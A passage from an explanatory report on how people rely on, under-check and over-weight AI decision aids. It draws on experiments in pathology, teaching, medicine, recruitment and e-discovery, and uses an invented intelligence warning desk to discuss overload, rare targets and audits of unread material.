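The vertical bars remove the sign of each difference, so the score always lies between 0 and 1 but doesn't show the direction of the shift. An analyst who starts at 30%, sees the aid's estimate of 60% and drops to 15% scores 0.25, the same as one who rises to 37.5%. The score therefore makes the first analyst appear to have relied on the aid, even though they distrusted it.

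### Pathologists and tumour cells

Rosbach and colleagues used both this variant and a statistical model in an experiment with 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists. More than half had over 15 years' experience. Participants estimated what percentage of the cells in an image of tissue were tumour cells. Laboratories use this estimate to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test, and an overestimate can lead to a false negative. Pathologists normally make the estimate by eye, because counting the cells takes too long.

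The participants first judged 20 images alone. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images with an AI's estimate and markings of the cells it had detected on the screen. In each round, they judged half of the images under a ten-second countdown. The AI was a real cell detector whose estimates were very accurate for about half of the images and substantially too high or too low for the rest.

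Estimates were closer to the reference answer with the AI. The average distance fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without a countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one.

Rosbach and colleagues measured the harm using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing. They counted cases where a participant working alone had been on the correct side of the threshold but then followed the AI to the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 judgements, or about 7%. An earlier review of other medical specialties had found rates of 6% to 11%.

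In another 29 judgements, participants switched from the wrong side to the right side to agree with the AI. Switches to the AI's side were therefore more often wrong than right, even though participants' percentages had become more accurate on average. A laboratory that cares mainly about the 25% line would rate this aid less favourably than one that cares about the percentage.

How often wrong advice overturns correct judgements is a useful measure of harm, but the rate depends on which judgements are counted. The 7% is a share of all judgements, including those where the AI was right and this error couldn't occur. A tester could instead count only the cases in which the person was right and the AI was wrong. If there had been 152 such cases (an invented figure), people would have abandoned their correct judgement in 25% of them. This second rate is better for comparing how well people resist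 errors, because the first falls whenever the AI makes fewer errors, even if people resist them no better.

For the pull of the AI, the researchers fitted a model that predicts each participant's second estimate from that participant's first estimate and the AI's estimate. The coefficients show roughly how much each contributed:

| Judgements | Own first estimate | AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 0.44 |
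| No countdown | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Countdown | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| AI closer to the truth than the participant | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| AI further from the truth than the participant | 0.64 | 0.30 |

Relative reliance also rose, from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. There were 19 overturned judgements in each condition. The estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but with so few cases the difference could easily be chance. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

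Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the AI's estimate had a moderate anchoring effect and that time pressure strengthened it. They count any systematic shift towards the AI as anchoring, whether or not the shift was warranted. The AI was closer to the truth than the participant in 297 judgements and further away in 234, so the two seem to have been about equally good, and a sensible person would give the AI's estimate a weight of roughly a half on average. That is close to the weight participants gave it. Participants still seemed to move towards the AI when its estimate was worse than their own, which is stronger evidence of a problem, although they could not have known at the time which estimates were worse.

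The experiment also had no control condition in which people repeated the task without the AI. Everyone worked alone first and with the AI second. People rarely give the same estimate twice, and a second estimate will tend to be near the truth, as will a decent AI's. The second estimates would therefore have matched the AI's to some degree even if participants had ignored it. Some of the 38 correct judgements might also have changed without the AI. Hurried first estimates are probably less reliable, which would by itself tend to raise the AI's coefficient under the countdown. Participants probably did use the AI, since their accuracy improved, but the experiment can't show how much of the measured shift towards the AI's estimates it caused.

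Rosbach and colleagues also note that their sample was small and came from one professional network, that participants had no clinical information about the patients, and that a countdown for each image differs from the pressure of a day with too many samples. Other research on time pressure is mixed. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people with 25 seconds per decision disagreed with wrong AI predictions more often than people with 10 seconds. Rosbach and colleagues cite research on consumers' price judgements in which time pressure had no significant effect on anchoring.

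*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* gives some support to the finding about experience. Nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms (weak, bulging blood vessels) with and without an AI. Where the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers gave a rating of "unremarkable" 19 times out of 30 without the AI and 7 times out of 30 with it. Very experienced readers gave that rating 19 times out of 30 in both conditions.

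### How a test isolates the pull

A tester can separate the effect of an aid's estimate from the effect of a second look by giving different people different advice about the same case. Suppose a hundred analysts read the file on the hostile army and record a first estimate. The tester then randomly shows each analyst an estimate from the aid of either 60% or 20%. If the final estimates average 45% in the group shown 60% and 29% in the group shown 20%, a 40-point difference in advice has moved the final estimates 16 points apart, a pull of 0.4. The correct answer is the same for both groups, so it can't explain the difference.

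*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) uses a similar design for pension investments. Participants choose a portfolio, see an AI's recommendation and may revise their choice. Some see a recommendation from a model that favours riskier products and others from a more cautious one, although both models worked from the same information.

A pull of 0.4 shows that the machine's answer influenced the analysts, but that influence may be reasonable. To find out how much of it is anchoring, the tester can give another group a number that a computer drew at random, and tell them so. A random number is not evidence, so any movement towards it is a mistake. This test shows whether analysts are prone to anchoring at all, though the pull of a number they take seriously may differ.

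As a further check, testers can show some analysts the aid's estimate before the file and others the file first. Both groups end up with the same evidence, so their final estimates should agree on average if order has no effect.

The tester also needs a group that never sees the aid's estimate but gets the same chance to revise. This group's revisions show how much people change their minds anyway. The pathology experiment lacked this comparison. Keeping such a group separate can be difficult in real workplaces. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a breast-screening programme in which radiologists could read each scan with or without the AI-supported software. The list of waiting scans already showed which ones the AI had labelled "normal", and some radiologists read those with the AI software and then switched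 to the ordinary software for the rest. The AI's labels therefore partly determined which scans were in the comparison group, and the radiologists who read those scans could have seen the labels. The researchers had to change their analysis because of this.

### Who goes first

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. They read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group chose before seeing an AI's recommendation and could then revise, a second group saw the recommendation from the start, and a third worked without AI. Seven experts checked the answer key.

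Half of the recommendations were deliberately wrong but professionally worded. In one scenario, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The wrong recommendation was to call on pupils at random, on the assumption that the pupil's silence meant a lack of engagement.

When the AI's recommendation was wrong, trainees who had judged first gave the correct plan and reason 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the recommendation first. Those who judged first copied the wrong recommendation completely in 25.8% of cases, compared with 46.8% for those who saw it first. Trainees who judged first did about as well as the group without AI, while those who saw the wrong advice first did worse. When the recommendation was right, the two AI groups scored 65.2% and 66.2%, a difference well within chance, but the experiment was too imprecise to rule out a moderate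 loss from judging first.

People who judged first abandoned a correct answer after wrong advice in 10.3% of judgements. That is not far from the pathologists' 7%, but the 10.3% is calculated only from cases where the advice was wrong.

The recommendations were wrong far more often than a usable aid would be, and the participants were still learning their profession. Judging first changes the order, but it also makes people think the problem through and commit to an answer. Yan accepts that the experiment can't show which of these helped.

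Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) found a different result with clinicians using a better AI. In *From Tool to Teammate*, they gave 70 US doctors a customised version of GPT-4 and difficult cases based on real patients. Doctors who could consult the AI from the start scored 85%. Those who answered first, using ordinary references, scored 75% on their initial answers and 82% after consulting the AI. The difference between 85% and 82% was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which would decide what happens to a patient, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 percentage points higher.

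The quality of the advice probably explains much of the difference between the two experiments. Seeing the answer first is most harmful when the answer is wrong, and the doctors' AI alone did at least as well as the doctors did with its help. Still, when doctors answered first and then consulted the AI, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases and rose in 36%.

The AI also seems to have been influenced by the doctors. Those who answered first pasted their answers into the chatbot along with the case, though its instructions were to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's view. In a sample of 58 cases, its list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's initial ones 48% of the time if it had seen them, compared with 3% if it had not. A doctor who judges first and then shows the judgement to the AI may therefore not get an independent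 second opinion. Similarly, an analyst's first estimate is a better check if the aid produces its own without seeing the analyst's.

### When people give the aid too little weight

A good deal of research finds the opposite problem, that people give advice too little weight, as the radiologists in the Stanford X-ray experiment did. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* reports that people trusted their own judgement more than the adviser's even when it was no more accurate, whichever type of adviser they had. Despite receiving feedback after every round, they missed an average of 13% of the possible gains in accuracy.

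People may favour their own estimate over an adviser's because they anchor on it, or because they know the reasons for it but not the reasons for the adviser's. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022) discusses both explanations. In its experiment, general practitioners gave an algorithm's estimate of cancer risk an average weight of about 0.54, which is high for this kind of research. People often discount advice far from their first estimate, but *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites evidence that clinicians moved towards algorithms even when they strongly disagreed at first.

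A machine's answer doesn't always influence people more than a colleague's does. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader reviewed a first reading by either an AI or a person. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reading came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8%, against 85.0% with a person) because the AI raised more false alarms at the setting used.

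These findings are compatible with anchoring on the aid. A person can give good advice too little weight and bad advice too much, as the pathologists may have done, and still give advice a reasonable weight on average. A desk that responded only to that average might tell its analysts to trust the aid more, or less, in all cases, which would correct one error and worsen the other.

The way an agency describes an aid may affect analysts' estimates more than the agency expects. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets from more than 17,000 people. Participants moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Of the factors examined, only this information about the adviser independently predicted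 how far people moved. Since intelligence analysts often never learn whether they were right, a supplier's description may go on influencing their estimates for years.

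## Overload and lapses in checking

Overload occurs when a person receives more material or alerts than they have time to examine with the care the task needs. Busy analysts only glance at much of what an aid produces or don't read it at all, whereas an analyst who anchors on an aid's estimate has looked at the case.

The analysts at the invented warning desk can read 200 reports in a 480-minute shift, or one every 2.4 minutes. Suppose the managers worry about the two important reports the aid fails to flag, so they make it more sensitive. It now flags all ten important reports, but also 390 others. Reading all 400 leaves 1.2 minutes for each.

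If the analysts recognise 95% of the important reports they read at the slower pace, the shift might go in several ways:

| Aid | What the analysts read | Important reports found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 flags, 8 of them important | All the flags and 100 other reports, 2.4 minutes each | 7.8 |
| 400 flags, 10 of them important | Half the flags, picked at random, 2.4 minutes each | 4.8 |
| 400 flags, 10 of them important | All the flags, 1.2 minutes each, recognising 90% | 9.0 |
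| 400 flags, 10 of them important | All the flags, 1.2 minutes each, recognising 60% | 6.0 |

The aid's recall is 80% in the first row and 100% in the others. But the change helps only if analysts who read twice as fast still recognise at least 78% of the important reports. (Ranking the flags would let the analysts choose better than at random, though a ranked list has problems of its own.)

### What overload is not

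An analyst may also approve a wrong answer for reasons that have nothing to do with volume. To find out which problem a desk has, a tester can change one condition and hold the others steady:

| Problem | Example at the warning desk | What the tester changes |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | 400 flags arrive in a shift with time for 200 | The number of flags |
| Time pressure | One flag arrives and the commander wants an answer in a minute | The deadline for a single report |
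| Declining attention | Three flags arrive on a quiet night and the analyst misses the last | The hours already spent on watch |
| Reduced effort | Fifty flags arrive, but the analyst skims them because the aid is usually right | The aid's accuracy |

The countdown in the pathology experiment put participants under time pressure but did not overload them, since they had only 20 images to judge. Overload often causes time pressure, but an overloaded analyst can also spend enough time on each report they read and leave the rest unread.

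Bainbridge noted in 1983 that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. A break may restore attention, but it doesn't reduce the workload of an analyst with 400 flags to check.

Analysts can reasonably check an aid less when it is usually right, since checking takes time they could spend elsewhere. Checking less becomes a lapse when the aid's remaining errors are serious enough to justify the work of finding them.

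### Rare targets

Only 1% of reports at the warning desk matter, and people miss a larger share of targets as targets become rarer. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

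One explanation is that people who rarely find anything stop looking sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites evidence that many misses occur because the searcher never looked at the target. People may also fall into a habit of pressing the "no" key, or demand stronger evidence before they say yes. When few reports matter, demanding stronger evidence reduces the total number of mistakes, because an ambiguous report is more likely to be harmless. But it is a bad policy for a desk where missing an attack does far more harm than a false warning.

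The prevalence effect also differs from the decline of attention over a long watch. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the older experiments on attention used signals that appeared only briefly, whereas a scan stays on the screen until the reader moves on. An analyst's report also stays on the screen.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 cases with breast cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases were cancers. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in normal work. Rarity might not explain the whole difference, because radiologists may take more care when they know they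 are being tested. But Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that trained baggage screeners also miss targets more often when they are rare. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* is an exception. Even novices in that study did not miss rare lesions more often, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

Attempts to help people find rare targets have had limited success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe's group, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. Detection improved only when the group inserted short runs with many targets and told people how they had done, but false alarms also increased. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra cases with known targets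 did no better than having two people screen each case.

A trial in which half the reports matter will therefore probably overstate the share of important reports that analysts catch in their everyday work. A trial in which 1% matter, as at the warning desk, may do so too, because the share of targets in cancer screening and airport baggage checks is well below 1%, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026).

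A decision aid also changes how rare important reports are in the pile an analyst searches. With the desk's original aid, 8% of flagged reports are important, but only 0.2% of unflagged ones are. Analysts who search the 900 unflagged reports and miss the two important ones may be trusting the aid too much, or they may have stopped looking early because they hardly ever find anything there. A tester could separate these explanations by giving the same reports to other analysts without telling them that an aid had sorted them.

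### Alarms on computer networks

People who guard computer networks do similar work when they decide which software-generated alarms are real. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) describes two relevant experiments. In the first, from 2018, people's ability to spot malicious emails fell logarithmically as those emails became a smaller share of the total, so each halving of the share reduced it by about the same amount. In the second, from 2015, general expertise helped people detect attacks when they reviewed simulated intrusion alarms, but knowing the particular network did more for the accuracy of their decisions. Borrowing analysts from elsewhere to deal with a surge may therefore add less checking than the extra numbers suggest.

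Attackers can also choose how many alarms they set off. In *Cyber Vigilance*, Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues concluded from their research on attention in network defence that an opponent could use deception to "hack the human rather than the machine". Setting off hundreds of harmless alarms would add to the defenders' load and make real alarms a smaller share of the total. An intelligence desk faces the same risk, because a hostile service can plant reports.

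### Measuring overload

The most direct way to measure overload is to plot the error rate against the load. A tester could randomly assign 100, 200, 300 or 400 reports to comparable shifts, keep the share of important ones the same, and count misses and false warnings separately. The load at which the miss rate starts to climb is the desk's practical limit. This test takes many shifts because important reports are rare. If 1% of reports are important, a shift of 200 contains two, so the tester needs 50 shifts to see how analysts handle 100 of them. Raising the share would reduce the number of shifts needed, but the prevalence effect would then make the analysts look better than they are.

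Time per item is easy to record because software can log when an analyst opens and closes a report. A sharp drop in that time as the queue grows suggests skimming. But a short time can also mean that the report was easy or the reader skilled, and a long one may mean that the analyst took a break.

A secondary task measures how much attention the main task leaves over. While reading reports, the analyst also presses a key whenever a light comes on. If the analyst responds more slowly or misses more lights as the load rises, the reports are taking up more attention. These changes can appear before any errors do. Pressing the key adds to the load, so the tester also needs a group that reads without the secondary task, to check that the task hasn't made the reading worse.

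Questionnaires are even easier to use. In the best known, NASA's Task Load Index, people rate the mental, physical and time demands of a task, their effort, their frustration and their own performance. The ratings describe how hard the work felt, which can differ from how well people did it. For example, an analyst who has stopped checking may report that the shift was easy. People also interpret the scales differently and often fill them in afterwards from memory.

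Operators also cannot always tell which aid caused a failure. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied 26 people playing a naval strategy game with two AI advisers and 30 seconds for each decision. After poor results, the players often blamed the wrong adviser and changed decisions that had little to do with the failure.

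### When correcting the AI takes extra work

People's checking can lapse well before they are overloaded if approving an answer takes less work than rejecting it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,784 online workers in the United States.

Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and the participant judged whether it was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, imitating errors that language models make on this task. The first three figures were all correct or all wrong, depending on the group. Only the other seven counted towards the results, and four of those were wrong. Some participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one, while the rest only had to reject it.

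Those who had to type rejected fewer figures and let more errors through. Yet they judged 68% of the figures correctly, compared with 66% for the others, because they also rejected fewer figures that were right. Looking for the correct figure may have shown some of them that the AI was right. The difference in accuracy disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they took. Measuring only accuracy would miss the fact that typing made the check worse at catching errors. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct the rejected ones.

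A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Researchers cannot assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics might explain the difference. Scepticism also helped because more than half of the scored figures were wrong, and it would help less with a more accurate aid.

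Participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. A tester who plants only typing mistakes will therefore overestimate how well the checkers catch errors.

Neither a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants nor the quality of the first three figures had a meaningful effect. Total time had almost no correlation with accuracy, though people who took longer did somewhat better in the adjusted analysis. Beck and colleagues had no group working without the AI's figures, and everyone judged the same ten tables, so the experiment measures the effect of extra work per correction but not the effect of a longer queue.

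### Teachers and an obvious mistake

The online workers often lacked the knowledge to spot an error. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) avoided this problem by testing 1,339 working teachers in Greece. Each teacher read one pupil's exercise, with a list showing which of its five parts were right, and saw a mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers randomly told some teachers that the mark came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI. The mark was too harsh for exercises with four parts right, which deserved an 8, and too generous for those with only one part right, which deserved a 2. The teachers then gave their own marks.

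When the 5 was too harsh, the teachers' marks were on average 1.38 points from the fair mark if the 5 had supposedly come from a colleague, and 1.58 points, or about 14% further, if it had supposedly come from an AI. Goulas and colleagues report a 22% gap, based on a statistical model that adjusts for differences between teachers and estimates the gap at 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). When the 5 was too generous, the averages were 1.93 points for a colleague and 1.81 for an AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

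The errors that remained under both labels may be the bigger problem. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off. Even when the harsh mark came from a colleague and the list showed what was wrong with it, teachers on average removed only about half of the error, and they removed less of the error in the generous mark. Some teachers may have weighted the five parts differently, but the volume of work can't explain the remaining errors, since each teacher marked only one exercise.

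Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the AI's extra influence to teachers' belief that a harsh AI must be competent. Their evidence is weak, because the teachers rated the AI only after choosing a mark, and on average rated its ability below a colleague's. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Megalokonomou as saying that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant".

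This finding and the one about sceptics in the emissions experiment can both be true, because the studies made different comparisons. Beck and colleagues compared sceptics with enthusiasts, whereas Goulas and colleagues compared the influence of an AI's mark with that of a colleague's. Sceptics could check more carefully than enthusiasts even if teachers in general defer to a machine they say they dislike. The AI's extra influence was clearest among younger and more technologically confident teachers, though the differences between such groups were uncertain. Managers shouldn't assume that staff who complain about an aid are checking it.

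### Recruiters with better and worse AI

The best-known experiment on reduced effort is an older one, Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 job applicants to interview, based only on their mathematical ability. The applications came from people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so their true ability was known. Recruiters worked alone or with an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always, and they knew roughly how accurate it was. Only the last 32 applications counted, and more accurate recruiters earned a larger bonus.

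In Dell'Acqua's theory, people weigh the effort of checking against the chance that the machine is wrong. They therefore check a better machine less, which can make the team less accurate, as happened with the invented 94% aid.

The results are less dramatic than the title. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, worked out the recruiters' accuracy from Dell'Acqua's statistical estimates. The same method gives the other figures for recruiters:

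| Recruiters' AI | AI alone | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| Weaker | 75% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| Better | 85% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Perfect | 100% | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

The one-point difference between the weaker and the better AI could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Recruiters with the weaker AI did better only on a score that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, and that result was borderline (p of 0.05 or 0.06). They also spent longer on each application, which was a much clearer effect, but recruiters with the better AI spent about as long as those with no AI. So the weaker AI made people work harder, but there is little evidence that the better one made them lazy.

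Ethan Mollick describes the experiment differently in his book *Co-Intelligence*, which Collins quotes. He writes that recruiters with high-quality AI became lazy and careless, and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. The HBS AI Institute at Harvard still presents the experiment as part of its foundational research.

Collins objects that the recruiters with the better AI, if anything, relied on it too little. They would have scored 85% by accepting every recommendation but scored only 74.4%, so they must have overturned at least one in eight of the AI's right answers. Recruiters with the perfect AI had read that it was correct more than 99% of the time, yet they overturned about 15% of its answers, all of which were right.

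Recruiters were about as accurate in the second half of the 32 applications as in the first, even though those with the weaker AI worked faster in the second half. This is mildly encouraging about reviewer fatigue, but most recruiters finished the scored part in well under half an hour.

Collins also points out that the recruiters were told the better of the two imperfect AIs had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". This wording might have affected their effort more than the accuracy figures did. He expects the extra time and effort to replicate, but not the difference in accuracy. He suggests giving the better AI the more modest description. If recruiters then took more care, a desk could keep its best aid and describe it more modestly.

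## Evidence hidden by ranking

Suppose the warning desk replaces its flags with an aid that ranks each shift's 1,000 reports by importance. The analysts still have time for only 200, so they read the top 200. Nine of the ten important reports are among these, and the tenth is among the 800 that nobody opens.

An analyst can catch an aid's wrong estimate by comparing it with the file or simply finding it odd. The missing tenth report is an omission error that is unusually hard to notice, because the 200 reports on the screen look just as they would if the aid had missed nothing. Reading them more carefully won't reveal that another report is missing.

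A summary can hide evidence in the same way. Suppose forty reports describe a routine army exercise and one says that the troops are carrying live ammunition. A summary that leaves out that one report can still be accurate in every sentence, so an analyst who checks each sentence against its source will find no mistake.

Analysts find far more relevant reports by following a ranking than by picking reports at random. But an aid that ranks a certain kind of source too low will keep doing so until somebody corrects it, while random selection misses different kinds of report each day.

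### Recall at the reading limit

The recall of a ranked list depends on where the reader stops. If the top 100 reports hold eight of the ten relevant ones, the top 200 hold nine and the top 400 hold all ten, recall is 80%, 90% or 100%. Recall at the reading limit is the share of all relevant reports that are in the part people read. For this desk, it is 90%.

Research on searches that must find nearly everything uses a similar measure. *A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search* (2026) describes a "judging budget", the number of documents people can assess, which may depend on their time or effort. Its own results use a budget equal to the number of relevant documents. This makes different searches comparable, but at the warning desk it would mean scoring only the top ten reports, although the analysts read 200.

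The reading limit should come from records of what analysts open, because the official figure may be too high. If they get through only 100 reports on a busy shift, recall at the reading limit drops to 80%, even though the aid's ranking hasn't changed.

### How the RAND model works

Ish and colleagues built a mathematical model of aids that flag items for analysts to read first. It uses three kinds of information:

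- The data: how many items arrive each day, and what share of them are useful.
- The aid: its recall and its specificity, which is the share of useless items that it correctly leaves unflagged.
- The deployment: what share of the items analysts examine, and what share of the useful items they find.

Given all but one of these quantities, the model supplies the missing one, usually the share of useful items found. It assumes that analysts read flagged items first, in random order, and then use any remaining time on unflagged items, also at random. The expected number found is therefore:

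- precision × items read, if the analysts run out of time before they run out of flags;
- useful items flagged + (share of useful items among the unflagged × unflagged items read), if they get through all the flags.

The desk's original aid flags 100 reports, of which eight are important. Only two of the 900 unflagged reports are important, so an analyst who reads another hundred after finishing the flagged ones will find, on average, about 0.2 more.

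In this model, a false positive takes up reading time, and a false negative adds to the risk that remains when the analysts' time runs out. The model doesn't convert reading time and risk into a common unit, but a manager can use it to see how much risk each extra hour of reading removes. For a demonstration aid in the RAND report, reviewing 20% of the items finds roughly 90% of the useful ones, and finding almost all of them takes about twice as much reading. The manager still has to judge whether missing a tenth of the useful items is acceptable.

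The model also shows how a more accurate aid can be less useful. Ish and colleagues imagine an analyst who receives 10,000 images a day, ten of them useful, and can review 100. Without help, the analyst finds one useful image every ten days. An aid with 98% accuracy and 62% recall raises this to three a day. An aid with 99% accuracy but only 10% recall raises it to just one a day.

Most such aids score each item and flag everything above a threshold, which managers can adjust. The table shows the model's results for the warning desk at three thresholds, assuming analysts recognise every important report they read.

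| Reports flagged | Found if analysts read 100 | Found if they read 200 | Found if they read 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, of which 8 important | 8.0 | 8.2 | 8.7 |
| 200, of which 9 important | 4.5 | 9.0 | 9.3 |
| 400, of which 10 important | 2.5 | 5.0 | 10.0 |

In each column, the best threshold flags exactly as many reports as the analysts can read. With more flags, they spend part of their time on weaker candidates and leave stronger ones unread. With fewer, they finish the flagged reports early and pick the rest at random. Ish and colleagues show that this holds whenever the items an aid adds at a lower threshold are less likely to be useful than those it already flags.

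The best threshold therefore depends on staffing. Suppose the desk flags 200 reports, and half of its analysts leave for another crisis. If the threshold stays the same, the remaining analysts find 4.5 important reports instead of nine. If it is raised so that only 100 reports are flagged, they find eight. A ranked list avoids this problem because analysts who read from the top get the best result in every column without anyone choosing a threshold.

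Ish and colleagues acknowledge that real analysts choose better than at random, that usefulness comes in degrees, and that many warnings arrive one at a time rather than in a daily batch. They leave out opponents who try to fool the software. The model also treats useful reports as interchangeable, a limitation that matters for dissenting evidence. Finding nine out of ten counts as 90% even if the missing report is the only one that contradicts the other nine.

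### When only a machine has looked

An analyst may read intercepted messages saying that missile launchers have arrived at a base, but find no satellite images showing them. Ish and colleagues say that if only a machine has looked at most of the images, how to interpret this absence depends on how reliable the machine is.

Suppose the messages make it 60% likely that the launchers are there, but the software has found none in satellite photographs of the base. If the software detects 90% of launchers and never raises a false alarm, Bayes' rule lowers the probability to about 13%. With a detection rate of 50%, the probability falls to about 43%, and with 10%, only to about 57%. An analyst who doesn't know the detection rate can't tell how much the software's result should lower the probability.

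The analyst needs that rate for this kind of launcher in images of this quality, and the software's average score may not supply it. Ish and colleagues point out that the test images may not include a particular model of tank, or an adversary may introduce a new one after the test. Software may also struggle with images that people find easy.

A reader who sees only "no supporting imagery" in a report can't tell whether the software found nothing, whether it flagged something that nobody read, or whether a satellite photographed the base at all. The reader would learn more from "software searched twelve images of the base and found no launchers, and no analyst has examined the images".

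### Checking the unread pile

The obvious test, reading a random sample of what the analysts skipped, can easily miss a single important report. At the warning desk, one of the 800 unread reports is important, so a random check of 100 has a 12.5% chance of finding it.

A check that finds no important reports is weak evidence that none remain in the pile. Under the statistical "rule of three", if a random sample of *n* items contains no hits, the true share could be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For a sample of 100 this is 3%, because if 3% of the pile were important, the sample would miss all of them about one time in twenty. In a pile of 800, 3% is 24 reports. (An exact calculation gives 22, because the sample is a sizeable part of the pile.) If the analysts had found nine important reports and 24 remained, recall at the reading limit would be 27%. They couldn't tell from the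 check whether recall was that low or the true figure of 90%.

Rereading the top 200 doesn't help. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that labels from the selected items alone can't put any useful limit on what the selection missed, so the checker has to sample the excluded items. They also prove that, however the checker chooses the sample, the number of labels needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of excluded items divided by the number of missed items to be ruled out. At the warning desk, ruling out five or more missed reports with 95% confidence requires checking about 360 of the 800 excluded reports and finding no misses. Ruling out even one with the same confidence requires checking 760 and finding none.

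They also warn that a certificate can mislead when relevant items are rare. If 1% of all items are relevant, certifying that the relevant items the aid misses make up no more than 0.5% of all items guarantees a recall of only 50%. At the warning desk, five of the ten important reports could be missing.

A desk can't read all 760 unread reports every shift, but it can check a small sample each shift and combine the results. If each shift's unread pile contains one important report, checking 100 reports per shift for 30 shifts will find about four of the 30, with a 98% chance of finding at least one. That is enough to show that the aid is missing important reports and to suggest what kind, but it comes too late to act on most of the warnings.

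Checkers can also miss important reports, because the prevalence effect (people miss targets more often when targets are rare) will be stronger in a pile where so few reports matter. Mixing in reports known to be important and hiding the ranks from checkers may help.

### What lawyers learned about discarded documents

Lawyers have used this kind of check for years. In a large lawsuit, each side must search its files, sometimes millions of them, for documents relevant to the case. Software ranks the documents, and people read from the top and stop at some point. Lawyers then estimate "elusion", the share of unread documents that are relevant, by checking a random sample of them.

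*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes "an odd fixation on the number 2399", the sample size that estimates elusion (the share of unread documents that are relevant) to within two percentage points at 95% confidence. The unread pile may be very large. By the rule of three, if a sample of 2,399 contains no relevant documents, a pile of four million could still contain up to about 5,000. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that such margins of error make recall estimates seem more precise than they are.

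Sampling only the unread pile also ignores relevant documents that a person read and wrongly rejected. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives an invented example of five million documents:

| Pile | Documents | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and accepted | 250,000 | 450 of 500 | 225,000 |
| Read and rejected | 750,000 | 200 of 500 | 300,000 |
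| Unread | 4,000,000 | 40 of 2,000 | 80,000 |

A team that samples only the unread pile and trusts its readers' decisions on the rest will estimate recall at 76% (250,000 of 330,000). Sampling all three piles gives 37% (225,000 of 605,000). The example assumes very careless reading, and its author advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter checks.

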